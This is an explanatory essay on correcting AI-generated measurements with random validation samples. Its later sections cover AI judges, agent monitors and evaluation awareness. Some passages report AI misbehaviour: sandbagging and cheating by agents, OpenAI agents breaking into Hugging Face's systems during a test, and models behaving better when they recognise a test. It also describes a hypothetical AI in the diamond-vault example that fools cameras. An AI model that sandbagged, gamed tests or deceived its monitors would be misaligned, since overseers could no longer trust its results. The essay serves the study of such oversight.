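A hospital that randomly keeps AI out of a few colonoscopies can notice when the software gets worse. Researchers who use AI to measure things can also use a random sample to correct their results. They may have a language model label thousands of speeches, or have software find logged forest in satellite images, and then analyse the labels as data. They also directly measure a small random share of the cases, called the *validation sample*.

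### How a few errors can create a finding

Suppose 20% of each of two parties' speeches are hostile to immigration, and a model labels 95% of each party's speeches correctly. If all its errors are non-hostile speeches labeled hostile, the measured share is 25% for both parties, and the comparison is still right. But if all its errors for one party are instead hostile speeches labeled non-hostile, the measured shares are 25% and 15%, and the ten-point gap comes entirely from the errors.

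*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan 2024, revised December 2025) gives the general rule. When the AI's label is the outcome in a regression, the bias equals the relationship between the AI's errors and the explanatory variable, here the party. That relationship can exist even when the AI's accuracy score is high.

In 2020, Ceccherini and colleagues reported in Nature that logging had risen abruptly in several European countries from 2015, by 54% in Finland and 36% in Sweden. They added up the logged areas on a map that software makes from Landsat satellite images. *Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, 2022) compared the map with more than 120,000 field observations from the Finnish and Swedish forest inventories. Inventory crews return to the same plots every five years and record any logging.

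The field data showed that the map had suddenly become better at detecting logging after 2015, so it would have shown an increase even if logging had not increased. Breidenbach and colleagues calculated that the reported increases were too large by 188% in Finland and 851% in Sweden, so the corrected increases would be about 19% and 4%.

Ceccherini and colleagues had already answered earlier critics by checking the map against more than 5,000 points that people had classified from aerial photographs and Landsat images. This lowered their estimate to 35% for the two countries combined. Breidenbach and colleagues objected that Landsat cannot validate a map based on Landsat. If the satellite first detected an old clearing after 2015, the people checking the map could give it the same wrong date, whereas the forest crews did not depend on the satellite.

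Changing the language model or the prompt can change a finding. Ludwig and colleagues had several GPT models label 10,000 bills from the US Congress by topic, and related the topics to facts such as the sponsor's party. The estimated relationships varied in size and sometimes in direction.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and compared 2,361 statistical conclusions based on the models' labels with those based on human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By trying a few prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed.

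The 31% is not the share of AI-based findings that are false. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones, and errors were most common for results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o, and newer ones are more capable, but the problem remains. In a National Bureau of Economic Research lecture, *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models label speeches on immigration. The estimated gap in tone between the parties still depended on the model and prompt.

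### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that works with any AI system, whatever its inner workings. To estimate an average or a share, a researcher does the following:

1. Have the AI label a large number of cases, *N*, and average its labels.
2. Draw *n* further cases at random from the same population. Have the AI label them, and also measure each one directly.
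3. For each of the *n* cases, subtract the AI's label from the direct measurement. Average these differences and add the result to the average from step 1.

Suppose researchers want to know what share of the documents in an archive mention a strike. The AI labels 30% of 10,000 documents positive. People then read 400 further documents and find that the AI wrongly labeled 32 of them positive and missed 8. These are 8% and 2% of all 400 documents. The AI therefore overstates the share by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 24%.

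The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*V*ₑ/*n* + *V*ₐ/*N*)

where *V*ₑ is the variance of the differences between the AI's labels and the direct measurements, and *V*ₐ is the variance of the AI's labels. In the example, *V*ₑ is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964, and *V*ₐ is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.21/10,000), or about 3.2 points. For the 400 hand labels alone, it is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/400), or about 4.2 points.

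| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 30% | 0.9 points |
| 400 hand labels alone | 24% | 4.2 points |
| AI labels corrected with the 400 | 24% | 3.2 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin and is the only one that is wrong. Its margin allows for chance in the choice of documents but not for the AI's mistakes. Having the AI label a million documents would shrink that margin further, but would reduce the corrected estimate's margin only to 3.0 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 hand-checked documents. Researchers who didn't use AI would have to read about 700 documents to get a margin of 3.2 points.

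Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six problems for which they had the true answers. To show that the Amazon had lost forest, they needed 21 directly measured parcels of land with the correction and 35 without AI. Across the six problems, the correction reduced the number of direct measurements needed by 15% to 60%. The uncorrected AI interval missed the true value every time. The arithmetic for an average is much older than modern AI, and survey statisticians call it the *difference estimator*.

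A similar correction works for relationships between variables. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew 5,000 of the congressional bills and used existing human labels for 250 of them. They estimated how the AI's errors varied with the explanatory variable and subtracted that from the result. This removed nearly all the bias and gave more precise estimates than the 250 labels alone. Even 125 labels gave similar results. The correction also gives researchers less reason to search for a prompt that produces the result they want, because the corrected estimates are all of the same quantity, whichever prompt is used.

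### When the AI adds little

A poor AI can make the original method less precise than hand labels alone. In the archive example, this would happen if the AI mislabeled more than about 17.5% of the documents, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the AI labels less weight when they are less accurate. This also helps when the AI is fairly good. A formula in Dell and Rambachan's *Measurement with Validation Samples* (2026) implies that the best weighting would make the estimate in the example, which uses 400 hand labels, as precise as one from about 890 hand labels alone.

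*PPI++* claims that its confidence intervals always improve on those from hand labels alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail in small samples. For data that follow a bell curve, the AI labels help only when their correlation with the hand labels is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of hand labels. The minimum correlation is 0.35 with 10 hand labels and 0.1 with 102, and a useful AI should easily exceed 0.1.

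Baumann and colleagues found a more serious problem. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher who applies the corrections properly may therefore still be unable to tell whether an effect exists. Collecting more direct measurements reduces that risk. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing in advance how many to collect, and warns that people who count AI labels as direct measurements will plan samples that are too small.

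### Choosing which cases to check

The correction works only if the checked cases are representative of the rest. Random selection ensures this, apart from chance differences that the margin of error covers. Dell and Rambachan warn against the common shortcut of reading only documents that contain certain keywords. The AI's errors probably depend on the words in a document, so its accuracy on those documents may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the others.

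Cases can have different chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows each chance and none is zero. Suppose the AI flags 100 of 10,000 documents. People could read all 100 and a random 300 of the other 9,900, counting each of the 300 as 33 documents. That would use their time better than a plain random sample, which would contain only a few flagged documents. But finding a single positive that the AI missed among the 300 would raise the estimate by 33 documents, so the result could still be quite uncertain.

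Researchers can also concentrate hand labelling on the cases where the AI is least reliable, as Duan and Pelger (2026) do in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*. In a study of news sentiment and stock returns, their method gave an interval about half as long as the one from human labels alone.

The checked cases must also stay out of the AI's training data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a model looks too accurate on cases it has learned from, which makes the interval too narrow. Dell and Rambachan avoided this when they corrected an index of economic policy uncertainty based on newspaper articles. They used a quarter of the human labels for the correction and the rest to train the model. Researchers should likewise tune prompts on documents outside the checked sample.

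### Small groups and rare errors

A sample large enough for the whole archive may be too small for parts of the archive. If the archive contains equal numbers of documents from ten newspapers, the 400 checked documents include about 40 from each, and the margin for one newspaper is about 10 points. To get a margin of 3.2 points for every newspaper, people would have to read 4,000 documents. A group that makes up 1% of the archive would have only about four documents in a random 400, so the researchers would have to sample it separately.

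The AI's error rate differed between the two political parties. Assuming that the rate is the same in every group saves work, but here it made a gap appear between the parties when there was none.

Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. The table shows how many randomly chosen cases people must check to estimate an error rate to within half its value, using the usual formula for a 95% margin of error.

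| True error rate | Margin of error | Cases to check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5 points | 140 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 15,400 |

When errors are very rare, the margin for the correction can also be misleading. If the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, about two in three random samples of 400 contain no errors at all. In those samples *V*ₑ is zero, so the formula gives the same margin as if the AI made no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

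### When the model or the world changes

A validation sample measures the errors of one version of a model on one kind of material. Suppose an update reduces the AI's false positives from 8% of the archive's documents to 3%. The true share is still 24%, and the AI now reports 25%. If the researchers keep subtracting 6 points, they will publish 19%, and the improvement in the AI will have made their result worse, as with the forest map.

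Researchers can prevent unannounced updates by downloading a model and keeping that version, but the material it analyzes can still change. Journalists may start using new words for a strike, or a new satellite may take sharper pictures. Researchers then need new direct measurements to update the correction.

A small ongoing sample will reveal such changes only slowly. If people check 50 documents a month, the margin of error for one month's correction is about 8.6 points, so the 5-point change in the example could easily go unnoticed. Pooling a year's checks would reduce the margin to 2.5 points, but would mix documents from before and after the change. When an institution knows that its model has changed, it should draw a larger sample at once instead of waiting for more monthly checks.

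### Comparing AI models with each other

Some researchers have no validation sample because there is no agreed way to measure what they are studying. They can have several AI models label each document. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Three raters who answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the true share of positives and two error rates for each rater.

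The method requires raters to err independently of each other once the true answer is fixed, but language models' errors are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found substantial correlations, especially among the more accurate models. Dell and Rambachan cite the paper's finding that, among 349 models on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Dell and Rambachan also rejected independence in their own tests on congressional bills and immigration speeches.

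Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the assumption of independence and estimate a range instead of a single figure. Suppose an AI flags 30% of documents, and outside evidence shows that it catches at least 90% of positives and wrongly flags at most 10% of negatives. The true share of positives is then between 22% and 33%. Having the AI label more documents would not narrow this range, but better evidence about its errors would. The outside evidence also has to apply to the documents being labelled. For example, an AI's success on exam questions is weak evidence that it will label political speeches accurately.

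Christensen and Hansen (2026), in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, offer corrections that do not need extensive validation data, which they say economists typically lack. But without a random sample, a correction has to rely on more assumptions about the AI's errors.

A researcher could also define hostility as whatever a particular model labels hostile. The labels are then correct by definition, but Ludwig and colleagues ask whether everyone would have to redo their studies when the next model appears. Readers want to know about hostility in the speeches, and under this definition they can't check whether the model has measured it.

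### Using direct measurements from another place

In other cases, good direct measurements exist, but only for another region or year. Dell and Rambachan cite a study in which Proctor and colleagues predicted 115 social and environmental variables from satellite images. The typical share of variation explained fell from 44% to 22% when the test areas were far from the training areas. In Dell and Rambachan's own test, a model of living standards trained in Kenya lost about 80% of its advantage over a simple average when they applied it to another country.

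To correct an AI's measurements with a hand-checked sample from elsewhere, the researcher must assume that something about the AI stays the same. *Measurement stability* is the assumption that its error rates are the same in both places. *Outcome stability* is the assumption that a given AI answer is equally likely to be correct in both places, so if 69% of the fields it flags in one region are really burned, 69% are in the other.

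Suppose surveyors visit a region where farmers burned 20% of the fields. The AI flags 90% of the burned fields and 10% of the unburned ones. It therefore flags 26% of all fields, and 69% of the flagged fields are burned, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. In a second region, which nobody has surveyed, the AI flags half the fields.

| Assumption | Calculation for the second region | Estimated share burned |
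|---|---|---:|
| Measurement stability | (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) | 50% |
| Outcome stability | (0.5 × 0.69) + (0.5 × 0.03) | 36% |

Surveying more fields in the first region would not settle which answer is right. Dell and Rambachan show that both assumptions can hold only if the true shares are the same in both regions or the AI's output perfectly reveals the truth.

They suggest asking what produces the signal. Burning changes how a field looks from above, and should do so in much the same way elsewhere, so measurement stability is a reasonable starting point. Phone records can help predict poverty, but the connection depends on local habits rather than a physical process, so they would start from outcome stability there.

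The forest map shows that a physical signal is not enough, because the satellite data and the software can change. The AI's results alone can sometimes show that measurement stability does not hold. For example, if the AI flagged only 5% of fields in the second region, its false positive rate could not still be 10%. Testing outcome stability requires direct measurements from the second region, and even a few dozen visits there might be more useful than thousands of old ones from the first.

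### When the human labels are wrong

If people mislabel the validation sample, the correction moves the AI's estimate towards their mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviews 46 texts on which AI models had disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of the 35 supposed errors by OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of the 31 by GPT-4o.

Suppose the same thing happened in the archive, and the AI was right about 10 of its 32 supposed false positives. Then the AI would have overstated the number of positives by 14 rather than 24 in 400, and the corrected estimate would be 26.5%, not 24%.

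Reviewing only the 40 disagreements is a kind of verification bias and cannot reveal documents that both the AI and the annotator got wrong. The argument study suggests that such shared errors are very rare, but the reviewers did not look for them. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would provide some evidence of how common they are. Like fingerprint examiners in blind verification, annotators should also label documents before seeing the AI's answer.

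Human errors do less harm if they are random. Suppose people mislabel 8% of each party's speeches, with equal numbers of mistakes in both directions. An AI mislabels 3% of one party's speeches and none of the other's, but all its mistakes are false alarms. The AI's mistakes create a three-point gap between the parties, while the human mistakes cancel out on average. The human labels are therefore the better reference for this comparison, even though the AI is more likely to label any single speech correctly.

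*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a correction that uses several human labels per item, any of which may be wrong. The correction needs further assumptions that the study's design cannot guarantee. For example, if all the annotators learned the same mistaken rule, comparing their labels would not reveal the error.

In their opening lecture, Dell and Rambachan argue that validation should rest on an explicit criterion that others can inspect and dispute, and should not favour people over machines as such. A small sample makes it easier to develop such a criterion, because researchers who could not afford to have experts label 10,000 documents may be able to afford 400. The experts can then write detailed rules, discuss borderline cases and revise the rules when they disagree.

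If an AI applies those rules better than any expert, researchers cannot get a reliable reference by having people read more. They need another kind of evidence, such as a field visit, an official record, or documents they wrote themselves so that the answers are known.

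## AI systems tested, graded and monitored by AI

AI developers also use AI to measure their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models had rated the work, so most of the evidence about AI's share of it came from AI.

### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of its research

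Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three measurements, one of which estimates how automated its AI development work is. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports that the company will publish them regularly. An AI judge made the estimate by assigning work to levels of automation. Claude collaborates with people at level 3, leads at level 4 and works with full autonomy at level 5. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, reports that more than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or above, 26% was at level 4 and none was at level 5.

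Nearly two-thirds of the work was therefore at level 3, so the estimate depends heavily on where the judge drew the line between collaborating and leading. If the judge wrongly rated 10% of the lower-level work as level 4, Claude led only about 18% of the work.

The February figure offers some reassurance, because a judge with that fault would also have put about 10% of that month's work at level 4, and the estimate was below 1%. If the same judge rated both months, it can rarely have made this mistake in February. It could have made it more often in August, when more of the work was probably close to the level 4 threshold. People could check by rating a random sample of the August work without seeing the judge's ratings.

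Park also lists what outsiders would need to verify each measurement.

| Measurement | Result | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by Claude | 26% in August | A common method, and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Monitors covered all agent actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The share of known misbehaviour that the monitors catch, and independent attempts to evade them |
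| Computing power for safety | 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July | Published definitions, and a second classification of a random sample |

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. An earlier review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows why that could help. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

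*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study that a METR team carried out between August and October on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

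Readers cannot check most of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. But METR was free to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

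### How an AI judge works

An *AI judge* is a model that grades model outputs. A developer gives it a question, an answer and grading instructions, sometimes with a correct answer for reference. The judge writes a grade, usually after some reasoning, and a program collects the grades. Judges can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers use the results to rank models, select training data and reward models during training, so a model may learn to repeat whatever its judge wrongly rewards.

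AI judges can be very good at finding definite errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI finds known errors in economic research papers in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Early reasoning models caught about 30% of them, and by July 2026 the best model caught 99%. These figures don't cover false alarms, which the researchers measured with a different model, or kinds of error that nobody had thought to test.

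Judging an AI agent's behaviour is harder. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had models judge records of agents' work that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities. Testers had mostly staged the sandbagging by telling a model to do badly, and models that sandbag on their own may be harder to catch.

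Even judges this good would produce many false alarms. If 1% of 100,000 records contained sandbagging, a judge would catch 800 of the 1,000 cases and wrongly flag 4,950 other records, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet for catching nearly every case.

METR had to rely on AI judges in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The agents left about 1,300 records, some of them millions of words long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence and warned that this AI was often unreliable. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR also had no protection against deception by its AI analysts.

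AI judges may also become more lenient when they have more rules to apply. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe an AI answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long list that included the same rule. Every model they tested became less consistent as the list grew.

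### Judges that share the errors they grade

Some AI judges also favour their own answers. A 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, covered in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less prone to this and could be more so.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models, especially the more accurate ones, often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection between the models.

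An AI judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own will mark a shared mistake as correct. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, a weaker model gets 65 right, and a stronger one gets 90 right.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 65 | 90 |
| Correct answers that the judge marks wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that the judge marks right | 9 | 6 |
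| Score from the judge | 69 | 86 |

The judge's scores show a gap of 17 points, while the real gap is 25. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer that tests its newest model with an older judge may therefore underestimate the improvement. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each pair of judge and model against ground truth.

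### What a panel of judges adds

Many developers use several judges and take a majority vote. This works very well if the judges err independently, even when each is only moderately accurate.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

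A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

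Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The questions were often ambiguous, which may explain some of these errors, but difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The panel also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that those errors are more independent.

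Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both accept a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of false claims.

| False claims each model accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
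|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

In one of their tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another test, that share rose slightly. The last row of the table suggests that a developer may gain more from a more accurate judge than from a less similar one.

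Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models, in separate questions, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, the test misses the error because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Models trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so this test is weakest for the models that developers would most like to use.

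A human reviewer can provide a more independent check, but only by reaching a decision without the AI's help. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned the option that the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have several reasonable answers, so the analysts may not have been making mistakes. But their approval would give an employer little evidence beyond the agent's own opinion.

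### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used for real. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats.

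The researchers asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test. Without being asked, a model might not consider the question, or might behave the same way whatever the answer. Developers' *system cards*, the reports they publish about new models, provide some evidence on both points. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to such suspicions, the model misbehaved more in some tests, which shows that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

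Evaluation awareness can also make outside testing much less useful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo found no new serious misbehaviour, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without developing new experiments, which would have taken too long.

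A test that a model recognises resembles a declared proficiency test of a forensic analyst. It can show what the model can do, but it is weaker evidence of what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. The 13% for Sonnet 4.5 is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The same is true of the 6% of blind tests that analysts at Houston's crime laboratory reported recognising. Unlike the laboratory, AI developers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

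### What real use can add

Developers can avoid staged tests by looking at what a model does for real users. They can also take conversations that users had with an older model and have a new model write the next reply, as OpenAI described in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). These conversations give the new model fewer clues that it is being tested, because they come from users trying to get something done.

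The method works less well for agents, which run programs and change files. A developer can't safely repeat a real payment, so it has to simulate the bank, and the model may detect the simulation. Ordinary conversations also provide little evidence about rare situations, such as a chance for the model to steal its own weights. Nobody knows the right answer to most users' questions, so the developer usually needs an AI judge to grade the replies.

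Results from AI monitors can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's monitors blocked 0.002% of its agents' actions, which could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitors missed most misbehaviour. If the 50 or so cases that people review each week are ones the monitors flagged, the reviews can expose false alarms but not missed cases. If people instead reviewed 50 randomly chosen actions a week and found no misbehaviour, the rule of three would put an upper bound on the misbehaviour rate of about 6% after one week and 0.12% after a year. Planting known misbehaviour would show much sooner how often the monitors miss it, but only for the kinds that somebody thought to plant.

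### A faulty benchmark and a public loss curve

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works, so the benchmark doesn't need an AI judge. Software developers screened the problems before the benchmark's release in 2024. For more than a year, AI companies used its scores to compare their models.

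In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had picked 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and at least six software engineers had reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of these problems were faulty, mostly because their tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

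The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, but it amounts to about 82 of the 500. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, unless it had memorised the details that the tests required. A score above that could reflect memory instead of skill. The engineers reviewed problems that a model had failed, so they were likely to find tests that reject good solutions. To find tests that accept bad ones, somebody would also have to review a sample of the solutions that passed.

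In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models on part of the company's own code, which gave outsiders data to analyse themselves. In pretraining, before a model learns to answer questions, developers train it to predict text. Its loss is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. The text supplies the correct answers, so no judge is needed. OpenAI published the data even though it gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

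Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the results for 13 models in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

Others could then dispute what this meant. In the online post *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, so the jump might be a one-off. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which could affect the comparison. Two broader indexes of AI capability had not sped up in the same way. METR's tentative explanation for this gap is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår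 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

OpenAI's engineers found faults in the benchmark by reading its problems and tests, and METR calculated a trend from published numbers. METR could not measure the loss because the code is private. An error in OpenAI's measurements would therefore carry over into every outside analysis. In December, Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He warned that loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Companies that agreed to limits based on loss would need another measure for that stage.

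### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, people can check an AI's answer without trusting any AI. A mathematician writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, where every symbol has an exact meaning. The AI then writes a proof in the same language, and a fairly small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel rejects any invalid step, regardless of how the AI found the proof or whether it was trying to deceive.

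On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read carefully. The communities certified it as correct on November 21, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25.

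People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The Riemann hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone defined the zeta function incorrectly in Lean, the kernel could accept a valid proof about a different function. Lean's standard library also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a statement that doesn't exclude division by zero may not mean what its author intended. If a statement's conditions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

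Reviewers must also check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, but Lean can list a proof's assumptions automatically. Reading a short statement and its definitions is far easier than reading the whole proof. Lean's shared library already contained a definition of the zeta function that other mathematicians had used. The kernel could also contain an error, but other programs can check the same proof.

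Most questions about AI have no formal statement to check. The proof checker Lean can verify that a program meets a written specification, but nobody has written a specification for honest medical advice. Formal proof is therefore a very strong check on some of an AI's work, but it doesn't make the AI more trustworthy on other tasks.

### When the AI controls every sensor

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI whose mistakes no outside measurement would reveal. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the vault's camera would show after any plan, and people choose the plan with the best predicted video. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI could understand that this would happen, while people would see a diamond in the predicted video and approve the plan.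 Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a plan that fools them too.

The researchers therefore propose finding out what the AI knows by training a *reporter*, a program that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer.

But two different reporters would give the same answers in all those cases. An honest one translates what the AI knows, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't supply correct training answers then. So there is no reason to expect training alone to produce the honest reporter.

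Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the honest reporter, and look for a plausible case in which each would fail.

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to help people understand harder cases | People can then supply more correct answers | Some cases may remain beyond even people with AI help |
| Prefer the simpler reporter | Imitating a person's beliefs requires a model of that person | Translating the AI's concepts into human ones may be more complicated still |
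| Prefer the faster reporter | Working out what a person would conclude takes computation | Translation may take even longer |
| Require answers that fit together | False answers may contradict each other | A deceived person's beliefs can also be consistent |

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center found a possible failure for every proposal they considered. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem in the worst case.

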